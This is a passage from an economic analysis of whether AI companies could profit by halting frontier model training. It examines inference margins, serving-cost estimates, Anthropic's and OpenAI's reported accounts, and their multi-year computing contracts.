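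Patel seems right that companies would have to keep paying for research as long as their rivals kept improving. But a permanent cost doesn't rule out profit. Carmakers have been designing new models for a century and can still make money. In Amodei's steady state, spending stays constant while the models keep changing.

### What a full halt would add to profit

A full halt would double the $50 billion profit in Amodei's example if sales held up and the company could get rid of its research machines. The company would also save most of its researchers' pay, which the example leaves out.

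That advantage lasts only until the company has lost half its revenue. If sales halve every year after the halt and serving costs fall with them, the company makes $100 billion in the first year, then $50 billion, $25 billion and $12.5 billion. After four years it has earned $187.5 billion and has almost no business left, whereas it would have earned $200 billion by continuing to train on a constant budget. If Patel is right that the profits would last only about two months, the halted company would earn about $17 billion, which it would have earned in four months if it had kept training.

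The case for a full halt also weakens as the business grows. A constant training budget doesn't stop a company from serving more customers. If the company in the example kept research at $50 billion while doubling its spending on computing for customers to $100 billion, it would have $300 billion in revenue and $150 billion in profit. Ending research would then raise its profit by only a third, while putting twice as much revenue at risk as before.

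## Whether serving existing models earns more than it costs

If an AI company loses money serving its existing models, halting frontier training reduces its losses but can't make it profitable. AI companies have mostly kept their serving costs secret, so outsiders have tried to estimate them from leaked financial figures, the prices other companies charge to run similar models, and chip prices.

### What OpenAI earned from GPT-5

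Sevilla and colleagues had financial figures for OpenAI as a whole but not for GPT-5 alone, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. This "GPT-5 bundle" includes older models such as GPT-4o. They published their estimates in January 2026 and revised them in March, raising their estimate of serving costs.

OpenAI's revenue passed $1 billion a month in July and reached about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. Assuming steady growth, the researchers estimated revenue of $6 billion for the four months. To estimate serving costs, they used a press report that OpenAI's gross margin on inference was 33% in 2025, which implies that it spent $8.8 billion on inference that year. They gave the bundle a share of that spending proportional to its revenue and added $200 million for other equipment, for a total of a little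 over $4 billion. That leaves roughly $2 billion of gross profit, a margin of about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%.

The 30% margin is mostly the reported 33% applied to a shorter period, so it is only as reliable as that report. The researchers did more of their own analysis of the other operating costs. After they subtracted staff, marketing and administration, but not research or Microsoft's share of revenue, the margin was about −5%, with an interval of −30% to 10%.

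The −5% is more relevant to a halt than the 30%. If OpenAI had ended all research in late 2025 and changed nothing else, it would have roughly broken even before paying Microsoft, and those payments would have put it at a loss. The researchers point out that marketing costs usually grow more slowly than revenue, so the gross margin may be a better guide to what a larger OpenAI could earn.

One estimate of GPT-5's development costs is based on the assumption that work on it began after April 16, when OpenAI released an earlier model called o3. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development between then and GPT-5's launch, and made $2 billion of gross profit in the four months after the launch. At a constant $500 million a month, recovering the $5 billion would have taken about ten months, two and a half times as long as GPT-5 stayed in the lead. Given the uncertainty in the gross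 margin alone, it could have taken anywhere from seven to thirteen months.

A company might recover its research costs sooner if it spreads them over a successor model too. When the researchers included GPT-5.2, gross profit rose to about $4 billion by early 2026, but development costs rose to more than $7 billion. They thought another three months of sales might be enough to break even.

Models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). That is partly because Anthropic keeps replacing its own models, so this figure doesn't show how long customers would pay for an old model if the company offered nothing newer.

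A company considering a halt only has to ask whether future revenue will exceed the future cost of serving customers and running the business. It can ignore payback because it can't recover money it has already spent on research. Payback matters to investors deciding whether to fund another model.

### What other companies charge to run open-weight models

Several companies rent chips and sell access to open-weight models. Two of them, Together AI and Fireworks, each have more than $1 billion in annualized revenue, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). These hosts don't pay to develop the models, and they compete to sell the same product, so their prices should be fairly close to the cost of serving.

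In the spring of 2026, writers on AI forums used this argument to show that frontier companies must be making money on inference. Their example was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Independent hosts charged about $1.74 per million tokens of input, the text a model reads, and $3.48 per million tokens of output, the text it writes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The leading American companies charged $2 to $5 for input and $12 to $25 for output, for models that were only somewhat better. If a model priced at $5 and $25 cost no more to serve than DeepSeek's, its maker would keep at least 65% of the input price and 86% of the output price.

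But a frontier model may well cost more to serve. Large models typically use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the computing required depends on these active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 50 billion active parameters. Nesov, the LessWrong commenter, estimated that frontier models have around 1 trillion, or 20 times as many. If the cost of serving a model rose in proportion to its active parameters, the hosts' prices would imply a cost of about $35 per million tokens of input for a frontier model, seven times the highest price anyone was charging. The hosts' prices are therefore consistent with either a large profit or a large loss on frontier models, depending on how many active parameters those models have, which the companies don't disclose.

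The hosts might also be losing money. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving and that private lenders are covering the difference. List prices are also a poor guide to some hosts' finances. Activant Capital says 95% of the tokens Fireworks processes come from models adapted for particular customers, a service it can presumably charge more for.

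### Calculating the cost of a token

Nesov estimated costs from the hardware rather than from the hosts' prices. He assumed that a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 systems, containing about 400,000 chips, costs $15 billion a year, or $4.30 per chip per hour. Each chip can perform 10 quadrillion simple operations a second, and he assumed that a company gets 60% of that in practice. Reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or about 2 trillion operations for a model with 1 trillion active parameters.

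At that rate, a chip processes 3,000 input tokens a second, or about 11 million an hour. At $4.30 an hour, input costs about 40 cents per million tokens. Higher-precision arithmetic would halve the speed and double the cost to about 80 cents, which Nesov rounded up to $1. Anthropic was charging $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, which implies a margin of 80%.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because a model generates them one at a time, whereas it can process thousands of prompt tokens at once. For each output token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Companies make this affordable by running many customers' requests together, so that one fetch serves all of them. But each request also takes up its own memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far.

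Long conversations therefore limit how many requests fit on a server. Nesov considered a server with 14 terabytes of memory, half of it available for conversations. It would need to hold about 2,500 requests to keep its chips busy. If each request contained 300,000 tokens, that would leave only 9 kilobytes per token, and he thought a frontier model probably needed at least 15 to 22. With fewer requests, the chips are idle more often while data is read from memory. He estimated that generating output costs 6 to 15 times as much as processing input, or $6 to $15 per million tokens, while Anthropic charged $25. He thought the profit on output might disappear in conversations of a million tokens.

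The overall margin depends on how customers use the model. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found that its own staff used about 300 input tokens for each output token in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Over 90% of the input was text that the model had already read and stored, for which Anthropic charged 50 cents per million tokens. SemiAnalysis estimated that customers paid an average of 99 cents per million tokens for this kind of work, compared with list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output.

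The table below combines that pattern of use with Nesov's costs. It assumes that the model has already stored 90% of the input and that handling a million stored tokens costs the company 10 cents.

| Type of token | Millions of tokens | Customer pays | Estimated serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored input | 270 | $135 | $27 |
| New input | 30 | $150 | $30 |
| Output | 1 | $25 | $6 to $15 |
| **Total** | **301** | **$310** | **$63 to $72** |

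The result is a gross margin of 77% to 80%. The margin depends most on the 10-cent figure, which is a guess. If stored tokens cost the company as much as it charges for them, the margin falls to between 42% and 45%.

A newer LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, makes a similar calculation for two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Using guesses of 650 billion and 1.3 trillion active parameters, it calculates gross margins of 83% to 89%. If costs rise in proportion to size, a model with an 83% margin would have to be almost six times its guessed size before it lost money.

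Nesov's method probably understates costs, though. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it gives a cost of about 6 cents per million input tokens, even on an older generation of chips, while independent hosts were charging $1.74. Competing hosts are unlikely to keep 97% of the price, so calculations of this kind probably leave out a lot, such as machines that sit idle when demand is low. A large company that is short of capacity will have fewer idle machines than a small host, so the method may be more accurate for Anthropic.

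### Estimates of Anthropic's margin in 2026

According to the investor Tunguz, Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar it earned in 2024, a gross margin of −94%. By December 2025 the company was projecting a margin of around 40%. In the first half of 2026, several writers put it above 70%.

Many of these estimates trace back to SemiAnalysis, so they are not fully independent. The economist Brad DeLong reports a rise from about 38% to over 70% within a year and links to the firm's newsletter. The LessWrong post on Opus 4.8 compares its results with the firm's figures. Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, as saying that a megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million, while Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Those numbers imply a margin of 70% to 80% at the peak.

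Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) explain in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that SemiAnalysis builds its estimates from separate figures for each product, price tier and type of customer. They add that a Wall Street Journal report on Anthropic's finances confirmed SemiAnalysis's work. SemiAnalysis sells this research to investors, so it has a reason to advertise its accuracy.

Dylan Patel calculated that Anthropic's margin must be at least 72% after its annualized revenue jumped from $9 billion to more than $40 billion, according to Podcast Digest's *The Supply and Demand of AI Tokens*. The margin would be higher if some of the computing Anthropic added had gone to research. Demand was so strong that the company could tighten usage limits and restrict free accounts without losing its paying customers. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the rise in margins to a steep fall in the cost of producing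 each token.

Anthropic's prospectus then showed an even higher margin, about 85% for the first half of 2026. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* took this as evidence against the view that AI companies sell their services at a loss. The margin was also well above what many analysts had expected. Creative Strategies' *Anthropic and the Intelligence Utility Thesis* put the consensus forecast in the 70s by 2028 and estimated 58% using its own cost model.

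### Which costs count

Some of the gap between OpenAI's 30% and Anthropic's 85% reflects real differences between the businesses, especially in free use, which took up almost half of OpenAI's serving compute. Sevilla and colleagues cite press reports that serving OpenAI's paying users cost about $4.5 billion in 2025, which implies a margin of about 66% on those users, twice the overall figure.

A company can report a much higher gross margin, without saving any money, by counting the computing for free users as a marketing expense. OpenAI reportedly spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, compared with $300 million in all of 2024, and the researchers suspect that the larger figure includes this computing.

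The table shows roughly how OpenAI's margin in late 2025 changes as more costs are subtracted from revenue. The first row uses full-year figures.

| Costs subtracted from revenue | Margin |
|---|---|
| Computing for paying users | 66% |
| Computing for free users as well | 30% |
| Microsoft's share of revenue as well | 10% |
| Staff, marketing and administration as well | −25% |

If OpenAI had halted frontier training and kept the same customers and contracts, it would have earned the bottom figure. It could have reduced some of those costs by restricting free accounts, but it would have lost the people who start on a free account and later pay. Advertising could cover part of the cost instead. OpenAI projected ad revenue of $2 per free user for 2026, or almost $2 billion in total, which is about half of what free users cost it in 2025.

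Sales through cloud providers raise a similar problem for Anthropic, which counts the provider's cut as a marketing cost. SemiAnalysis distinguishes cloud providers that own the model they serve, and so have the same economics as an AI company, from those that only distribute someone else's. If part of the provider's cut pays for machines that run Claude, that part is a serving cost, and the 85% margin is too high. But all of Anthropic's costs other than serving and research came to about 30 cents per dollar of revenue, so its margin would still be about 55% even if all of them were serving costs.

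Subscriptions are harder to judge because customers pay a flat fee for very different amounts of use. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) cites an experiment in which a $200-a-month ChatGPT plan provided usage worth about $14,000 at list prices before it reached its limits. CodeSOTA concludes that list prices must be almost entirely profit, since no business would give away 70 times what it charges.

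That doesn't follow. To break even on a customer who used the full allowance, OpenAI would have to serve tokens for 1.4% of the list price, far below any of the estimates above. If serving cost 15% of the list price, that customer would cost OpenAI $2,100 a month. OpenAI is probably relying on most subscribers to use much less than they could. At 15%, a subscriber is profitable up to about $1,300 of usage a month, less than a tenth of the allowance. Anthropic is less exposed to heavy subscribers, because subscriptions made up only 21% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

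AI companies may also be getting computing at below-market rates. Microsoft reportedly gives OpenAI such a discount, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*. The size of the discount isn't public, but if it were 30%, the $4 billion of computing behind the GPT-5 bundle would have cost $5.7 billion at market prices, and the gross margin would have fallen to about 5%. Microsoft might also offer a smaller discount to a partner that had stopped developing new models.

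### The argument that companies sell AI below cost

The technology writer Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry, argues that AI companies lose money running their models as well as training them, and that investors subsidize their low prices. Axios similarly claimed in early 2026 that AI companies effectively lose money on every complex query. It compared AI to the cheap Uber rides of the 2010s, which became more expensive once investors wanted profits. May Habib, the chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Axios that AI companies would raise prices after going public "because they have to".

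This argument is most convincing for flat-rate subscriptions, which some businesses also use. In February 2026, 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products went through personal plans, according to Axios, citing data from the expense-tracking company Ramp. The argument is weaker for customers on usage-based pricing, who pay for each additional token. Axios also says that AI companies' margins are still negative, but the same article gives Anthropic a margin of about 40% for 2025. The article seems to confuse gross margins with overall losses.

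To answer the critics fully, a company would have to publish audited serving costs that included free users and any computing its cloud partners supplied, all valued at market prices. No frontier company has done this. But Anthropic's total computing bill provides a partial answer, because it doesn't depend on how the company divides its costs between research and serving. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that the company brought in about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all of that second-quarter spending had gone to serving customers, its gross margin would have been 52%. The same calculation gives 42% for the third quarter, when the company rented expensive machines at short notice.

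Those figures would turn into a loss only if the cloud providers' cut hid a lot of costs or computing was very heavily discounted. The technology analyst Evans (2026) had concluded by June that inference clearly had positive gross margins, although he thought the industry was far from settling how to price it.

The same test doesn't work for OpenAI. In 2025 it spent about $17 billion on computing and earned $13.1 billion in revenue, so whether it made money on inference depends on how much of that computing went to research. Sevilla and colleagues put the research portion at $8.3 billion. If more than half of that $8.3 billion had gone to serving customers instead, OpenAI would have lost money on inference even before paying salaries.

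## What company accounts would show without training costs

If research had cost Anthropic nothing in the first half of 2026 and its sales had stayed the same, it would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI would still have lost $1.7 billion in 2025.

These figures add each company's research spending back to its operating result. They are upper limits on what a halt could achieve, because they still include all the sales from newly trained models.

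### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, gave investors their first detailed look at the company's finances. An amendment a week later added third-quarter figures. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the 2026 figures.

Over the first three quarters of 2026, Anthropic went from an operating loss of $1.7 billion to its first profit and then back to a smaller loss. It kept training new models throughout, and its quarterly computing bill rose from about $3.4 billion to $9.9 billion.

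Anthropic's research costs for the first half of the year are fairly easy to estimate. It spent about $6.5 billion on computing other than serving, and the table below allows for up to a quarter of that going to uses other than research, such as free users or employees using Claude in their own work. Research and development cost $9.7 billion in total, and the table treats the part that wasn't computing as research staff.

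The third quarter requires more guesswork because Sacra's $9.9 billion computing figure covers both serving and research. The higher estimate of research compute assumes that serving cost 15% of revenue, as it did in the first half. The lower estimate assumes 30%, about what serving would have cost if half of the $5 billion of short-term computing had gone to customers on top of the usual amount. After excluding the $2 billion of donation charges, the table counts 40% of the remaining non-computing costs as research staff, roughly the same proportion as in the first half.

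| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| **Actual operating result** | **−0.7** | **−0.6** |
| Research compute | 4.9 to 6.5 | 4.8 to 7.3 |
| **Result without research compute** | **+4.2 to +5.9** | **+4.2 to +6.8** |
| Research staff and other research costs | 3.2 to 4.8 | 2.3 |
| **Result without research staff either** | **+9.0** | **+6.5 to +9.0** |

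The final figure for the first half doesn't depend on how research spending is split between computers and people. The third-quarter range is wide, but the company is comfortably profitable throughout it. Even if all computing spending that quarter had gone to serving customers, the company would have made about $1.7 billion after excluding only the cost of its research staff.

Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing more about its customers' usage. Strauss and O'Reilly want US regulators to require AI companies to report how many tokens they process, along with the revenue and cost per token, much as oil producers have to report barrels.

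The table also assumes that Anthropic could hand back its research machines at no cost, which its contracts may not allow.

### OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, but Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* was the first to report its audited statements for 2024 and 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. In 2025 the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It spent $7.5 billion on providing its services, $19.18 billion on research and development, $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion on administration.

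The research figure is well above the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimated before the statements leaked. It includes $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training models. Sevilla and colleagues estimated research compute at $8.3 billion. The table uses a range of $8.3 billion to $10.59 billion, though the true figure could be higher if OpenAI also rented research machines from other suppliers.

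Their estimate of OpenAI's inference spending, $8.8 billion, was higher than the $7.5 billion the company recorded as its total cost of providing services. Either the estimate was too high or OpenAI recorded some inference spending elsewhere in its accounts. Only $527 million of the marketing budget went to Microsoft, so little of that spending can be there unless it went to other suppliers. If some of it is in the research budget, halting training would save less than the table suggests, because OpenAI would still have to serve those users.

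OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which cites a person familiar with the company's report to investors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives the same revenue figure, credited to Bloomberg, and attributes its loss figures to The Wall Street Journal. The $10.9 billion loss excludes pay in shares, which was another $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting. Including share pay gives an operating loss of about $13.5 billion and total costs of about $23.5 billion.

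None of these reports lists research costs separately. The table is therefore based on the assumptions that research made up 50% to 65% of OpenAI's third-quarter costs, compared with 56% in 2025, and that research compute's share of costs was the same as in 2025.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 10.0 |
| **Actual operating result** | **−20.9** | **−13.5** |
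| Research compute | 8.3 to 10.6 | 5.7 to 7.3 |
| **Result without research compute** | **−12.6 to −10.3** | **−7.8 to −6.2** |
| Research staff and other research costs | 8.6 to 10.9 | 6.0 to 8.0 |
| **Result without research staff either** | **−1.7** | **−1.8 to +1.8** |

OpenAI could not have made a profit in 2025 just by ending research. For every dollar of revenue, it spent 57 cents on providing its services, 44 cents on sales and marketing, and 12 cents on administration, a total of $1.13, down from $1.26 in 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, it may have been close to breaking even without research costs, but determining whether it would have made a profit requires knowing its research budget.

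Marketing makes the biggest difference to this result. OpenAI spent five times as much on sales and marketing in 2025 as in 2024. If it had ended research and halved that spending, it would have made a profit of about $1.1 billion, provided it kept all its customers. Without new products, it might have lost some of them.

### How growth changes the answer

Smaller AI companies do much worse on this test. Epoch AI broke down the spending of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025. Without any spending on research compute or staff, it would still have lost $71 million. On the same basis, Z.ai would have lost $30 million in the first half of that year.

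Anthropic was in a similar position as recently as 2025, when its costs still exceeded its revenue even without training. It now does well on the same test mainly because its revenue has grown much faster than its other costs. Excluding donation charges, its non-computing costs fell from about 64 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 44 cents in the second and 33 in the third.

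Revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which was close to the 48% growth in the last quarter of 2025, before the surge of early 2026. Four quarters of growth at 47% would still multiply revenue almost fivefold. Growth may have slowed again. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, an increase of 23% over a period of three months or slightly longer.

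OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter. Its losses, not counting pay in shares, grew more slowly, so they fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. According to The Information, revenue growth had been slower before that and recovered as demand picked up for OpenAI's newer models and business products. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its recent models at a time when OpenAI had released an impressive one.

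If some of each quarter's revenue depends on recent research, leaving training costs out of a company's accounts removes the cost of that research but keeps the sales it produced. The error is probably small over a single quarter, because most of the models on sale already exist when the quarter begins. Over two or three years, it could amount to most of the company's revenue.

On the other hand, customers can keep finding new uses for an existing model. Customers who were already paying Anthropic in September 2025 were spending around nine times as much a year later, a net revenue retention of about 900%. Better models explain some of that, but businesses also take time to work out what they can do with AI. A company that halted frontier training might therefore keep growing for a while.

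Falling prices make it harder to profit by halting training. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Usage grew quickly enough to make up for this, but it might not at a company that had stopped improving its product.

### Costs that would survive a halt

The bottom rows of both tables assume that a company could dismiss everyone in its research department. In practice it would have to keep some of those staff, or hire others, to fix faults in the models, protect them from theft, and find new ways to stop people misusing them. Any updates would also need people and computers.

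If each company kept a quarter of its research staff and a tenth of its research compute for this work, Anthropic's profit in the first half of 2026 would fall from $9 billion to about $7.5 billion, and OpenAI's loss for 2025 would grow from $1.7 billion to about $5 billion. These fractions are guesses, but OpenAI would have made a loss in 2025 even if both were zero.

Enforcing rules against misuse also reduces revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue, or roughly $2 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. A company that stopped frontier training would probably need to enforce its rules at least as carefully as before, since people would have longer to find weaknesses in an unchanged model.

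AI companies that stopped training would still pay partners for as long as sales continued. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Strauss and O'Reilly note, and the company doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. If the providers kept an average of 20% of those sales, they would have received at least $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Microsoft would have received $2.6 billion in 2025 from a 20% share of all OpenAI's revenue.

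Microsoft collects much more than that from OpenAI as a supplier. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on providing its services, and close to half of OpenAI's total spending. A halt would reduce Microsoft's sales of research computing, but OpenAI would still depend on Microsoft for most of its other computing.

AI companies would also still have to pay for the computing their free users need, and advertising doesn't yet cover that cost. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its advertising business was on track to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is perhaps a quarter of what its free users cost to serve in 2025.

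Anthropic's donation charges were unrelated to training, though they may be smaller in other quarters. Without them, its third-quarter operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion, even with its usual research spending.

### Why cancelling only the final runs saves much less

A company would save little by cancelling only the final training runs that produce its new models and keeping the rest of its research going. Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, described earlier, found that most research compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final runs. Researchers use experiments to choose training data, test new designs and find out which methods still work at a larger scale, and many of these experiments don't lead to improvements.

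A rough calculation suggests that some final runs are cheap. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to Nesov's figures, used earlier to estimate serving costs, an Nvidia chip costs $4.30 an hour and can perform 5 quadrillion operations a second in higher-precision arithmetic. If training achieves 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 14 million chip-hours and cost about $60 million.

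In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about a hundred times the cost of a $60 million training run on computing other than serving. Cancelling ten such runs would have saved $600 million, not quite enough to cover its operating loss of $693 million. Ending all research would have saved $9.7 billion.

The calculation probably underestimates the cost of final runs. Anthropic's largest models may have used much more computing, and reinforcement learning is less efficient because much of the time goes to generating text. But even if final runs used a quarter of Anthropic's research compute, cancelling them would have saved only about $1.6 billion in six months, or a sixth of the cost of research.

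A company that cancelled its final training runs and continued everything else would still bear most of the expense of developing a new model, without having one to sell. It could use some of the research to improve its updates or make its existing models cheaper to serve. To save a lot of money, it would have to end the experiments and lay off many of its researchers, which would make it much harder to start again.

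### Why net losses are misleading

Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was about 40 times its operating loss. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of the net loss, or 94%, to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financial instruments. This non-cash charge, described earlier, grows when the company's shares become more valuable.

The same accounting rule explains most of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first nine months of the year. The charge on the notes and similar instruments was $94.3 billion. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, identifies another $8.8 billion in the first half from revaluing agreements to issue such notes.

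If investors marked down Anthropic's value after a halt while the notes were still outstanding, the company would owe noteholders less valuable shares and would record a gain. It could then report a very large net profit in the worst quarter of its history. Once the notes convert into shares, these gains and losses will no longer appear in the accounts.

OpenAI's 2025 results have the same problem. News reports, including *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026), said that it lost $38.5 billion. That was the part of the loss that belonged to OpenAI itself, after other investors in its subsidiaries took their share. The full net loss was $60.35 billion. Subtracting the other investors' share only divides the same loss among more owners, although Zitron describes it as removing costs. Both figures reflect a $41.55 billion charge connected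 with OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. That charge had nothing to do with running or training models, so neither figure is much help in judging the effect of halting training.

Cash flow is more informative. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more than they paid out in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a net outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. US accounting rules include interest received in operating cash flow, and the company earned $2.4 billion in interest in that period, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Without the interest on its investors' money, Anthropic's figure would have been closer to $4 billion.

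That figure may become less reliable as Anthropic changes how it pays for computing. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that the company used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more of the machines directly and spreading their cost over several years. Companies often record payments on this kind of lease as financing rather than as an operating cost. Anthropic's operating cash flow could therefore look healthy while the company was still paying large sums for machines it no longer needed for research.

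By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Parekh. After counting what customers paid, developing every Claude model by then had used less than $10 billion of investors' money. Anthropic could keep training for years without raising more, as long as its spending didn't grow too far ahead of its sales.

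### Google can pay for training from other businesses

Outsiders can't subtract training costs in the same way for Google, because its parent, Alphabet, doesn't publish separate accounts for its Gemini models. They wouldn't learn very much from such accounts anyway. Google can build Gemini into its search engine, office software, phones and web browser, as Sacra notes, so a better model may pay for itself by keeping people on products that make money in other ways. Google also trains and serves its models on chips it designs, which can make serving cheaper.

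OpenAI and Anthropic have to pay for research with revenue from their models or money from investors. Google can also use profits from search advertising. If investors stopped funding AI companies, OpenAI would have to cut its research drastically unless its sales rose very quickly. Anthropic could continue its research at roughly the present scale, and Google could keep increasing its budget as long as Alphabet's shareholders allowed it. Alphabet's recent negative free cash flow suggests that shareholders' patience will matter, but Google doesn't need to halt frontier training to avoid a loss.

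If Anthropic stopped training, Google would have a weaker competitor but might lose some of its best customer's business. Google owns part of Anthropic, supplies much of its computing, and has at least $121.3 billion of future cloud sales to it under contract.

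## What happens to computing capacity already ordered

Without research costs, Anthropic would have made about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, but only if it could have stopped paying for its research machines the day it switched them off. It rents most of its machines on multi-year contracts, so the savings from a halt depend on whether it can cancel the capacity it no longer needs or find someone else to pay for it.

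### Four outcomes of the same halt

In the example that Amodei gave Patel, a company takes in $150 billion in revenue, spends $100 billion on computing, half of it for research, and makes a $50 billion profit. Suppose it ends all research and keeps its customers.

| What the company does with the research half | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing bill ($ billion) | Profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
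| Cancels it | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Sells it all as inference at the old price | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Leaves it idle and keeps paying | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Sells it all as inference, but all its prices halve | 150 | 100 | 50 |

The company doesn't have to sell all of the spare capacity to benefit. If it sold only a third at the old price, it would make $100 billion, as much as if it had cancelled everything. It would also make $100 billion if it sold all of the capacity and its prices fell by a third.

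The company could also rent the machines to someone else. If it recovered 60 cents for every dollar they cost, its profit would be $80 billion.

These cases assume that the company has ordered no more computing for next year than it uses now, which is unlikely if it was growing before it stopped training. If it had ordered $200 billion of computing for next year and couldn't cancel any of it, it would lose $50 billion on sales of $150 billion.

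### How much Anthropic and OpenAI have ordered

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic raised its future commitments from about $895 billion to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, including about $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. After those 12 months, payments average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

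Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due. Based on the serving costs assumed in the previous section, serving its customers at that rate takes perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion of computing a year. If Anthropic halted frontier training at that level of sales and couldn't cancel any of its orders, it would spend $50 billion or more a year on capacity it didn't need, and would make a loss even before paying its staff.

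Anthropic could afford such losses for a while. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion, with another $14.8 billion of credit available. But it has few long-term commitments from its own customers. Kahn reports that it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales in June 2026, although it has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to spending a minimum amount over several years.

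OpenAI had signed $730.4 billion of computing contracts by mid-November, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of this and Microsoft for $250 billion. The same tally lists $671.5 billion for Anthropic, which excludes data-centre leases and some other commitments that Anthropic counts in its own total. Some contracts are counted at the maximum the customer could spend, so either company may end up paying less.

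OpenAI also has a spending plan, which is easier to change than a contract. The company expected to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to a July presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The plan and the contracts overlap, so adding them would count much of the computing twice.

### What the contracts allow

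Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033. It owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver.

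Sean calculates that these minimums come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. That is already more than Anthropic would need to serve its third-quarter customers.

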